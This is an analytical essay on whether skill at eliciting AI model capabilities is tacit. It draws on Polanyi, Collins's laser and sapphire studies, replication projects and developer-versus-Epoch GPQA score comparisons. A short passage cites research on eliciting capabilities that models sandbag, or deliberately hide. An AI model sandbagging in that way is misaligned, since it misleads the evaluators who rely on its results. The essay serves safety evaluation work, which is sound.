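# Testing whether skill at eliciting AI capabilities is tacit

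## What capability elicitation is, and what would show the skill to be tacit

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Testers use prompts, tools, software built around the model, and sometimes further training. Elicitation matters most in safety testing, because testers who only ask a model plain questions will often underestimate what it can do, and a determined misuser will try other methods. Companies run these tests on their own models, as do outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government.

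Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks and get different scores, a difference called the elicitation gap. When the model's developer scores higher than an outside team, one possible explanation is that the developer's staff have a tacit skill that the outsiders lack. A skill is tacit if people show it in practice but can't pass it on through written instructions alone. If this explanation is right, outside testers need people who trained at a developer to find a model's real limits. Otherwise, good documents and proper access to the model are enough, and a regulator can demand both.

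### One model, two results

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can use a 200,000-line server log to find the account with the most failed logins on a certain day. In a bare prompt, the tester pastes as much of the log as the model can take and asks the question. The model names a plausible but incorrect account.

Now the tester gives the same model a shell, a command line where it can run programs. The model searches the whole file and finds nothing, because the log uses an unusual date format. It records this in a notes file that serves as its memory, and the software allows it a second try. The second search uses the right date format and finds the right account. The score has risen from 0 to 1, although the model has not changed.

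The software that supplied the shell, the notes and the retry is called a harness (many sources say "scaffold"). Somebody had to work out that the model needed those things, which is easy in this example. It is harder on a task that runs for hours and leaves a transcript hundreds of pages long. The tester has to find where the model went wrong, guess whether a better prompt or a different tool would have prevented the failure, and judge when further tries are pointless. The claim that elicitation skill is tacit is mostly about this kind of judgement.

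The common techniques are simple enough to list. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which calls elicitation part science and part craft, gives five:

- prompts that push the model to plan or to break a task into parts
- tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- several answers to the same question, from which the tester or the software picks the best
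- an agent scaffold, which takes the model through rounds of acting and revising
- several copies of the model that criticise one another or debate

According to AISI, research has found gains from such methods comparable to those from five to twenty times as much training compute.

None of these five alters the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates methods that change only the input from methods that retrain the model. In the first group, it tests few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt (five in that paper), and response prefill, where the tester writes the opening of the model's answer. The second group includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct demonstrations and which the paper describes as the most widely adopted approach. A small number of demonstrations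 can bring back an ability that a model has been hiding. Fine-tuning can also draw on human skill directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) trained GPT-4o on 72 research trajectories from its two top performers, to see whether the model would then produce research that helped in judging which answers were correct. This taught the model by example, without any attempt to write down what the top performers were doing right.

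Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give a way to write down what differs between two teams. They treat a score as an inference about capability, and they object to the usual assumption that everything in it besides capability is random error. For one test item, their model of the observed score is

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

where θ is the model's capability on the item, s(x) is the shift due to the phrasing of the question, r(h) the shift due to settings such as sampling temperature, g(c) the shift due to context such as the system prompt, and ε is noise. The dots leave room for other influences, and a harness would be one. If two teams test the same model on the same items, θ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the difference in the shifts, plus noise. An elicitation gap is therefore a fact about two teams' choices, so long as both really have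 the same model. (Fine-tuning complicates this, since a retrained model may have a different θ.)

The developer's score in the equation is not necessarily the highest the model can reach. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes elicitation procedures as exposing different fractions of a model's latent behaviour, so what testers have observed is a lower bound that better elicitation raises. A developer's team can also miss abilities, and an outside team can get a higher score.

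### Knowledge that nobody has said, and knowledge that resists saying

The term "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known statement of the idea, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may even hold a false theory of how she does it. She relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and her riding would falter if she switched her attention to the acts themselves.

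His medical example is closer to elicitation. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside under a teacher's guidance. A tester who reads the transcript of a failed attempt makes a similar diagnosis when judging whether the model lacked the ability, misread the task, or failed because a tool was broken.

Polanyi argues that skills are tacit even though people teach them, because instruction always leaves a gap that the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort. A pupil who bridges it has discovered something the teacher did not manage to say. Polanyi concludes that all knowledge ultimately has a tacit structure. This may be right as philosophy, but it is too strong to be useful for a test. If every sentence in a manual relies on the reader's tacit understanding, then elicitation skill is tacit, but so is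 the skill of following a recipe. A test should ask more narrowly whether the outside team lacks something that writing addressed to competent testers fails to supply. On this approach, know-how is codified when a competent stranger can use the written version without further help.

The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied physicists who were struggling to repeat a delicate measurement on sapphire crystals. He defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot pass on, or have not passed on, in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. The words "or have not" let in a great deal. He finds at least five kinds, and each has a plausible counterpart in elicitation (the counterparts are illustrations, and do not come from him):

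1. Concealed knowledge. The expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it. A developer might publish a score and leave out the system prompt that produced it.
2. Mismatched salience. The expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. An outside team might polish its wording for weeks when the trouble lies in how the harness discards old text.
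3. Ostensive knowledge. Words fail, and pointing or demonstrating works. The sapphire physicists had no vocabulary for the right amount of grease on a thread. A tester might point to a line in a transcript and say that this is what giving up looks like.
4. Unrecognised knowledge. The expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit. Neither notices.
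5. Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge. People speak their first language grammatically without knowing how they do it, and others acquire such abilities only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

A frank expert and a persistent questioner could get secrets and knowledge left unsaid through mismatched salience onto paper. Unrecognised knowledge is harder to write down because nobody knows it is there, though Collins notes that much of it becomes explicit as a science matures. Uncognised knowledge cannot be written down, at least for now. Ostensive knowledge is hard to put in a physics paper, since a physicist can't attach a greased thread to it. This is perhaps less of a problem in elicitation, where the expert is usually pointing at text and a tester can attach an annotated transcript.

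Collins's later classification, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe if someone put in the effort, from somatic tacit knowledge, which belongs to the body, and from collective tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, summarizes the collective kind as knowledge that explicit formulations convey with great difficulty or not at all. Somatic knowledge hardly matters in elicitation, since the work is typing and reading. So if testers seriously try to describe their skill and still can't, it is probably because they absorb a shared feel for models from a community that works with models every day. If the skill is tacit only in the relational sense, someone could write it down with enough effort.

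### The economists' objection

Economists have pressed this last possibility hardest. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) complain that people treat knowledge nobody has codified as if nobody could codify it. Kimble sets out their complaint at length in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. They divide knowledge into what has been articulated, what could be but hasn't been, and what can't be. Cowan, David and Foray set the third part aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on the second. They say that whether anyone writes that knowledge down depends on "the perceived costs and benefits".

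Writing knowledge down can take a lot of work. Kimble notes that the writers may first have to develop a conceptual framework and a language, and that they must then keep the text consistent as the activity changes. This work brings increasing returns in a stable field, but may not in one where the shared context keeps shifting. Elicitation seems to be a shifting field, since new models arrive every few months and habits that suited one may not suit the next. A developer team could therefore reasonably decide never to write down its methods, even if each could be explained in a page.

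Cowan and his co-authors also describe a case in which members of a group may once have learned from a written source, a "codebook", and now know it so well that they no longer open it. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, explains that an outsider unaware of this displaced codebook would think the group was relying on large amounts of tacit knowledge. Anyone who infers tacit skill from watching experts could make this mistake. For example, a developer's internal wiki that everybody read in their first week and nobody has mentioned since would mislead a visitor in the same way.

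Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that this objection blurs knowledge about the world (know-what) with skill and competence (know-how). They add that knowledge can lose some of its original characteristics when it is codified, and they deny that codification always represents progress. In elicitation, "This model does better with a notes file" is know-what and can be written down without loss, but the sentence does not contain the know-how of noticing, in the middle of a failed run, that a notes file would help.

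A test cannot settle this dispute in general, but it can avoid assuming the answer. The absence of a manual is not evidence for either side, because both expect it. Someone has to fund a serious attempt to write one, with the experts' full cooperation, and then give it to strangers. If the strangers reach the experts' scores on new work, the skill required for that work was codifiable. If they fail, the skill may have been tacit, or the manual may have been bad. Repeated failure of well-funded manuals would therefore strengthen the case for tacitness but could not prove it.

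Any verdict that a skill is tacit may also become outdated, because people may learn to write down in a few years what they can't write down now. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, split codification into building models, creating a language and writing messages, and argue that technical change has generally lowered the costs. Steinmueller (2022), in *Economics of knowledge codification*, likewise treats the boundary between the tacit and the codifiable as movable.

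### Four quantities

Four scores and a clock are enough to put the question in numbers. Let U be the outside team's unaided score, P its score after it receives a written protocol, K its score after it has also worked alongside the developer team, and D the developer team's own score. All four come from the same model on comparable tasks. Then:

- elicitation gap = D − U
- codified share = (P − U) / (D − U)
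- contact share = (K − P) / (D − U)
- time to parity = the working time a newcomer needs to match an expert team's score

With invented figures of U = 30%, P = 45%, K = 54% and D = 60%, the gap between U and D is 30 percentage points. The written protocol closes 15 of those points, so the codified share is 0.5. Contact closes another 9, a share of 0.3. Neither closes the remaining 6, a share of 0.2.

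The shares are ratios, so they are unreliable when the denominator is small or noisy. If each of these scores came from a separate run of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, the codified share of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.2. The 95% interval would then run from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which is almost uninformative. Giving every team the same tasks cancels some of the noise, but a gap of 5 or 10 points on a small benchmark is still too narrow to divide into shares reliably. If D is no higher than U, the shares have no useful meaning.

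The codified share also depends on what counts as a protocol. Suppose the developer team hands over its finished harness, and the outside team installs it and scores 60%. The codified share is 1, yet the outsiders may have learned nothing about how to build a harness for the next model. Collins lists such "turnkey" packaging as one way difficult procedures become routine, since it removes the need for the tacit knowledge without passing it on. The package is enough for someone who only wants this model's score. Testing the skill requires tasks, or a model, for which the protocol's writers had not already found the answer.

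The contact share is also not a pure measure of tacit skill, because people who work side by side tell each other secrets. Concealed knowledge is the first thing Collins expects a laboratory visit to reveal. The definition puts contact after the protocol for a related reason. An expert at the next desk will repeat much of what the protocol contains, and if contact came first, the effect of that information would be attributed to contact.

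Time to parity is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a long time might mean that the skill is tacit or only that there is a lot of documentation to read. The useful comparison is between newcomers who have only documents and newcomers who also have access to experts. Collins proposes a related "second order measure of skill", by which experimenters would report how hard a result was to get. In his example entry, the first success takes 17 months and about 165 runs, while a new sample later takes around 7 runs. Elicitation could be measured similarly, by the time newcomers take to match experts on a first model and the time they take on the next one, which could be very different.

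### What each explanation predicts

Tacit skill is one explanation for why developers and outsiders might report different scores, but there are four alternatives. Three explain a gap in some other way, and the fourth is that there is no gap.

| Explanation | Gap | Codified share | Contact share | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | Remains when access and effort are equal | Low, even though the writers held nothing back | High | Long with documents alone, shorter beside experts |
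| Secrecy | Remains until the developer discloses its methods | Low for published documents, near 1 for a full disclosure | Low after a full disclosure | Short once the secrets are out |
| Unequal access | Closes when both teams get the same model and permissions | Low | Low | Parity never comes without the access |
| Unequal effort | Shrinks as the outside team spends more hours and computing | Low, unless the protocol saves labour | Low, for the same reason | Roughly the time the developer team itself spent |
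| No gap | Within noise, or negative | Undefined | Undefined | Nothing to measure |

Secrecy is the rival explanation most easily mistaken for tacit skill, because in both cases outsiders can't learn the technique from published documents but can learn it by visiting people who use it. Collins's classification even counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge, though only, as Lynch points out, in relation to particular circumstances and relationships. The distinction matters in practice because disclosure would solve only the problem of secrecy. Developers also have a reason to keep secrets. Kimble reports a worry in the management literature that a firm risks its competitive advantage by making its tacit knowledge explicit, because competitors can then easily imitate it. Telling the two explanations apart requires a protocol that the developer has written with full candour, which outsiders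 have trouble confirming.

Unequal access covers anything that the developer team can do with the model and the outside team can't. The developer team might have a version without the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, permission to fine-tune, or several more weeks with the model before release. In the notation of Jo and Wilson, two teams with different versions no longer share θ, so the difference between their scores no longer measures elicitation. Contact between the teams can hide unequal access. If an outside tester spends a month at the developer's office and uses the developer's internal version there, K will rise and the contact share will look like evidence of tacit skill.

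Effort is also hard to separate from skill. Hours and computing budgets are easy to count and, in principle, to equalise, but knowing how much effort a task deserves is part of the skill. The sapphire physicists said they had mainly learned patience from their expert visitor. They had been accepting a poor reading after a morning's runs, while he would go on for days. Collins argues that someone who believed bicycle riding took one minute to learn would give up after a few falls and conclude that nobody could ride. An outside team that stops at 30% because it thinks the model can do no better is in the same position. The simplest protocol worth trying with that team is a single sentence telling it that the developer got 60%.

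## How other fields have measured tacit skill

Physicists, psychologists and surgical teams have all found that some people can do a task that others can't, even after reading the instructions. Outside testers of AI models may have the same problem. Researchers have studied such cases since the 1960s, and testers could borrow their study designs, though most of these designs have a flaw.

### Tracing who learned from whom

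The simplest design is to find everyone who has acquired a skill and ask how they got it. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) did this for the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at much higher pressure than earlier ones. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The device was not large, and the equipment was inexpensive, at £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built one could assemble the simplest version in a few days.

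In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, toured the laboratories, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. He worked out where each laboratory had got its know-how. Success was easy to judge because a laser either operates or doesn't.

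Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. He drew twelve such links, four of which involved a person moving for a long stay. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had built a working laser. Respondents described two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

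Collins may have missed some laboratories, because he found them by asking each one to name others, and a laboratory that had taught itself from journals might have had no contacts to name it. To look for isolated builders, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These searches found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already knew about. That is reassuring, but the searches were not very sensitive. If each independently found laboratories at the rate it found the seven known ones, an isolated laboratory had about a one in five chance of being missed by all three.

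Secrecy is a bigger difficulty. The early articles were mainly claims to have done the work first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done the work but never enables anyone else to do it. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some of their scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Outsiders who failed when working from these articles may therefore have lacked information that others withheld, rather than tacit skill.

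This objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence, because the experts themselves didn't know what mattered. One builder had four mutually contradictory theories of how his laser worked. A British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, and it failed. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what a circuit diagram leaves out. A visitor to a working laboratory would copy the metal frame that held a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, where its longer lead would have too much inductance for the laser to work.

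The diagram was correct but did not tell builders enough. Once somebody has noticed the problem, a single sentence saying to keep the lead short would fix it. The same is true of the electrodes in a later version. The source laboratory supplied equations for their shape, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory could not manage it. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing these methods would have saved about six months and £2,000. Much of the knowledge he traced was therefore tacit only in the weaker sense that nobody had written it down, even though somebody could have.

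Collins came close to a test of the stronger claim. A newer article gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, and an American university laboratory set out to build the laser from it. Its staff first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right, and after the call they changed the electrode material. The attempt was still under way when he published, but because of the call it could no longer test whether the article alone was enough. He also warns that he chose a field unusually well suited to illustrating his thesis, because it was new and experimental.

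### One team before and after a visit

His later study, on sapphire, uses a numerical score and follows one team over time. The quality factor of a crystal, or Q, measures how slowly its ringing fades after it is struck. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while no Western laboratory had reached even 100 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week working in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. He returned to Glasgow in June 1999, and after another week he and the Glasgow physicists measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

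Because Collins watched the work, he could list what the visitor did differently. The Glasgow group had pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run. The visitor halved this for exploratory runs, which left time for more of them. He hung the crystal on a short silk thread instead of the longer piece of steel piano wire they had used. The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, already mentioned pork fat where the thread meets the crystal and included a diagram with a very short suspension. But it did not convey how much these details mattered, so a reader could easily take the diagram for a schematic and overlook the fat.

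The before-and-after comparison is weaker because the crystal also changed. The visitor had left a piece of sapphire in Glasgow in 1998, and the group spent three weeks on it, trying 20 suspensions. When they wrote to him about their poor results, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. In elicitation, this would be a case of unequal access. The change of crystal can't explain the whole difference, because in 1999 the group got a similarly high reading from an American-grown sample.

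The visits also made the Glasgow group try harder. After a few days in Moscow they were convinced that the Russian results were genuine, although they had not seen a single high reading there, and they stayed convinced through months of failure. Collins argues that such trust leads to successful repetition, because people who believe in a result keep going. A contact share would include the effect of this trust, and it is unclear whether that effect should count as skill.

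The study did not include a laboratory that received the visitor's full method in writing but never met him. Collins describes the thread, the grease, the pumping times and the need for patience in a few pages, which would make a decent protocol for such a laboratory. He also mentions that an Australian group briefly reported a replication in July 1999, using a tungsten wire support. He calls it independent, which suggests that the visits helped laboratories get the result faster but were perhaps not necessary.

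### Newcomers cut off from experts

Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, used the opposite design in the 1960s, giving newcomers the public literature but no access to experts. This "Nth Country Experiment" was meant to test whether a country with limited resources could design a credible nuclear weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has collected the publicly available material on it.

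The participants were three physicists with recent doctorates. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it lasted until the spring of 1967. The participants worked part-time, for a total of about three person-years.

They could use published sources and unclassified computing help, but they communicated with the supervising committee only in writing because the organisers feared that an expert might give something away with a raised eyebrow. This rule is worth copying because it blocks unspoken hints and leaves a complete record of explicit ones. The isolation was still imperfect. The participants' report has a section on what they already knew and on possible leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, but the government's reviewers have removed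 its substance.

The weakest part of the experiment is how the laboratory judged the result. Nobody built or tested the design, so the verdict rested on expert review and calculation. According to Dobson, James Frank, the laboratory scientist who edited the report, told the participants afterwards that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, argues that the declassified record doesn't show that the experiment succeeded. The surviving fragments of the official critique mention that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the participants' numbers, and they call for less confidence in the prediction. He finds that, in the summary report, only the participants expected the design to work as planned.

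Documents in the National Security Archive collection weaken his point slightly. Frank opened the official briefings by calling the experiment a success, and said that this was one of only two facts about it that were not secret. But this is an organiser's verdict on his own experiment, and his reasons remain classified. Anyone running a similar test on elicitation should fix the success criterion in advance and have a third party apply it.

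The experiment also had no comparison group of similar physicists working beside experienced weapons designers, so we can't tell how much of the three years was due to limited contact with such designers and how much the task would have taken anyway. The three physicists were also far from typical. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

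MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing these weapons. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and a later team would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them. In *The Independent*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

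The two positions are more compatible than they seem. The Livermore participants produced a design on paper, which is much less than a working weapon, and their three years of work from public sources sounds a lot like reinvention. Frank himself told his audiences that passing on knowledge and understanding is much harder than passing on a few sheets of paper.

If newcomers who are given documents eventually match the experts, the documents may have taught them the skill, or they may be able people who rediscovered it through practice. A control group with the same amount of time but no documents would show how much rediscovery to expect. This group is easy to arrange in elicitation, and leaving it out would make a written protocol look more effective than it is.

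### The earlier protocol beside the revised one

A dispute in psychology closely resembles the one about elicitation. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology tried to repeat 100 published findings and succeeded with fewer than 40%. Critics replied that the replicators had used samples too small and had ignored advice from experts. In effect, they said that the replicators lacked the original researchers' know-how for bringing out the effect.

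*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this directly. The team selected ten replications from the project whose designs had raised concerns among the original authors before data collection. Only one of the ten had produced a statistically significant effect. The team revised each protocol based on their advice and submitted it to formal peer review. Three to nine laboratories per finding then ran both the earlier and the revised protocol, with a median total of about 1,280 participants per finding.

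They measured effects as correlations, on a scale where 0 means no effect. The medians were:

| Study | Median effect size |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications | 0.11 |
| New run of the earlier protocol | 0.04 |
| New run of the revised protocol | 0.05 |

In the formal analysis, the revised protocols had an advantage of 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method, so expert advice had made almost no difference.

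Running both protocols at the same time was important. If Ebersole and colleagues had run only the revised protocols, they would have compared 0.05 with the first replications' 0.11, and expert advice would have seemed to halve the effects. The new run of the earlier protocol shows that the advice did not cause the drop. Researchers studying elicitation could make the same mistake if they give a team a protocol and compare the team's new score with last month's, particularly if the developer has updated the model in between.

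The codified share can mislead when the expert score is too high. With 0.37 as the expert score, 0.04 as the outsiders' unaided score and 0.05 as their score with the protocol, the codified share is 0.01 / 0.33, or about 3%. That would suggest almost all of the original researchers' skill was tacit, but a likelier explanation is that the 0.37 was inflated. When the team combined all the evidence, including the original studies, the effects were 78% smaller on average than first published. A developer that publishes the best of several runs would also inflate the expert score, so a test of elicitation skill has to measure the expert team's score again under the same conditions as everyone else's.

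Expertise may still be useful. Hans IJzerman, one of the researchers, points out in the Center for Open Science's announcement, *Replications of replications* (2020), that these ten findings had already failed to replicate and may have been unlikely to improve whatever the experts advised. He proposes repeating the exercise on findings that are known to replicate but need complicated methods. That would test skill much better. The equivalent in elicitation is to choose tasks on which somebody has already shown, under observation, that the model can succeed.

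### Letting newcomers ask the author

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers published between 1984 and 2017. He recorded features of each paper to see which were associated with success. He did not read any released code, because it might differ from what the paper described, so the exercise tested whether the written description was enough to reproduce the work. The equivalent in elicitation would be trying to reproduce a result from a description of the harness, without using the finished harness.

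Raff criticises an earlier attempt to measure reproducibility for scoring papers on whether they described the method or shared the data, without checking whether doing so helps anyone reproduce the result. The same objection applies to judging an elicitation protocol by how complete it looks.

According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, clear writing and code snippets helped him, while step-by-step code that sent the reader to other sections got in the way. It also helped when authors answered questions by email. Needing that help doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit, because the answers were written down. If a few lines from the author get a newcomer unstuck, somebody could add those lines to the paper. They were missing because the author didn't know which lines a reader would need, which Collins lists as mismatched salience. An elicitation study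 should therefore count help by email in the codified share, separately from time spent side by side.

Comparing authors who reply with authors who don't has a selection problem, however, because authors choose whether to reply. Those who do may also write more carefully, or have newer papers whose details they still remember, and an author whose method never worked has a reason not to write back. The gap in success between the two groups would reflect these differences as well as any effect of the answers. An elicitation study could avoid the problem by having the developer's staff answer questions from a randomly chosen half of the outside teams.

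Biomedical researchers disagree about whether to allow such help. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* asked the original authors for data, materials and advice to make each replication as good as possible. It selected 193 experiments and completed 50. An experiment could go ahead only with a complete protocol, a laboratory and the materials, so the 50 are probably not typical of the 193.

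In *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, by contrast, the coordinators ask authors for unpublished details but withhold them from the laboratories doing the replications, because they think such details would make findings look more reproducible than the published articles alone allow. *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* explains that three laboratories each write a protocol from the same article, without consulting one another, and decide for themselves how to fill in missing details.

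The two policies answer different questions, so neither is right in general. The cancer project tested whether a finding holds up when the replicators have all the help they can get, and the Brazilian one tests whether a reader could repeat the work from the article. The three separate protocols are useful for elicitation as well. If three competent outside teams get the same instructions and make different choices at the same point, the instructions leave that choice to judgement, and the developer can then try to write down what it does there. Comparing the teams' choices is more informative than comparing their final scores, because scores vary by chance even when two teams do the same thing.

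### Ratings and learning curves

Laboratory visits and replications are slow, so management researchers have looked for faster measures. For *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, Zander and Kogut (1995) surveyed Swedish firms about the know-how behind their innovations. Respondents rated it on several scales, including codifiability (how far documents and software capture it) and teachability (how easily new workers learn it). They then compared these ratings with how quickly firms transferred production and how quickly competitors imitated the products. Know-how that was more codifiable and easier to teach transferred faster, but these qualities did not explain the speed of imitation.

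The difference between transfer and imitation makes sense if a firm shares its manuals with its own plants and no one else. An outside tester is somewhere between a plant and an outsider, since the developer may want the tester to succeed but does not want to publish its methods. The tester would learn little from a codifiability rating without some idea of how much the developer is willing to share.

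Ratings also depend on experts knowing what their skill consists of. The laser builders who passed on an impression of strict tolerances would have rated the wrong thing as hard. Ratings made after a transfer can also be biased, because someone who remembers that it was quick may decide that the know-how was easy to write down. Developer staff could reduce this bias by rating each of their techniques before any outsider tries to learn it.

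Learning curves rely less on opinion because they record performance as experience accumulates. In *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001) compared hospitals whose surgical teams were adopting the same new technology for minimally invasive heart surgery. Operations became shorter as teams did more of them, but the rate of improvement differed significantly between hospitals.

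A standard form of the learning curve shows how much such differences can matter. Let T(n) be the time that the nth operation takes:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

The exponent b is the rate of learning. Suppose two teams start at the same speed, one with b = 0.1 and the other with b = 0.3 (both invented figures). By the 32nd operation, the first team needs 71% of its original time and the second needs 35%. A single measurement at the start would show no difference between them, and a single measurement at the end would not show how much each had improved.

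In elicitation, the horizontal axis could show how many tasks or models a tester has worked on. Different slopes alone would not show that the skill is tacit. One hospital may learn faster because its staff write better notes, and another because the same people operate together every week. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to compare newcomers who have only documents with newcomers who can also ask experts. Operating time is easy to record, but a shorter operation is not necessarily better, and a tester who finishes quickly may have stopped too soon.

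### What carries over to elicitation

Elicitation is in some ways easier to study than lasers or surgery. Collins had to reconstruct from interviews who had told what to whom, and people forget where they got an idea. A harness can log every prompt, command and retry. Many teams can also work on identical copies of a model at once, which avoids the problem Glasgow had with its crystal, as long as the developer gives everyone the same version.

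Success is harder to judge in elicitation than in laser building. A laser builder can see that the device doesn't work, but a tester whose model scores 30% can't tell whether something is still missing, because nobody knows the model's true ceiling. The sapphire measurements are a closer parallel. Collins notes that a false low reading of Q is easier to get than a false high one, because a crystal can lose energy in many ways but has few ways to gain it unnoticed. Most elicitation errors, such as bad prompts, broken tools or giving up early, also lower the score. But scores can be falsely high if the answers were in the model's training data or the scoring software accepts wrong ones, so a team that scores higher than another may be more skilful or may have missed one of these problems.

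## Scores that developers and outside testers report for the same model

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes benchmark scores, and independent testers often run some of the same benchmarks soon afterwards. These pairs of scores are the easiest evidence on the elicitation gap to collect, because the testing has already been done. But nobody designed them as an experiment, so the two teams may have used different harnesses, settings, tasks or even versions of the model. We can learn about skill from a pair only if we can account for those differences.

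### Eight models on a multiple-choice test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models independently, compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
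| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

Dividing the difference between the developer's score and Epoch's by the standard error of Epoch's score gives z. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a z at least that far from zero. For GPT-5, z is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55, which gives a p-value of 0.59. The lowest p-value in the table is 0.32, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Epoch concludes that developers rarely overstate their GPQA scores.

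Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. That pair compares two outside teams, so it isn't evidence about the elicitation gap. The developer's score is higher in six of the other seven pairs, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favor. If developers and outside testers were equally likely to get the higher score, developers would lead in at least six of seven pairs about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a small developer advantage.

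The test is also least able to detect small advantages. With standard errors between 2.0 and 3.2 points, a difference has to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant, and a real gap has to be roughly 6 to 9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If every developer could reliably get three more points out of its model than Epoch could, most of the differences would still not be significant.

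Epoch could make the test more sensitive. A model that gets 84.5% of 198 questions right has a standard error of 2.6 points on a single run. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. If the error came mostly from luck between runs, averaging eight of them would cut it to less than 1 point, yet the figure for GPT-5 is 2.2. Most of it is therefore probably uncertainty about which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and that cancels when both teams use the same questions. A comparison question by question would pick up smaller gaps, though it would need the developer's individual answers as well as its total. (The test also has a flaw in the other direction, since it treats the developer's score as exact when that score has some luck in it too.)

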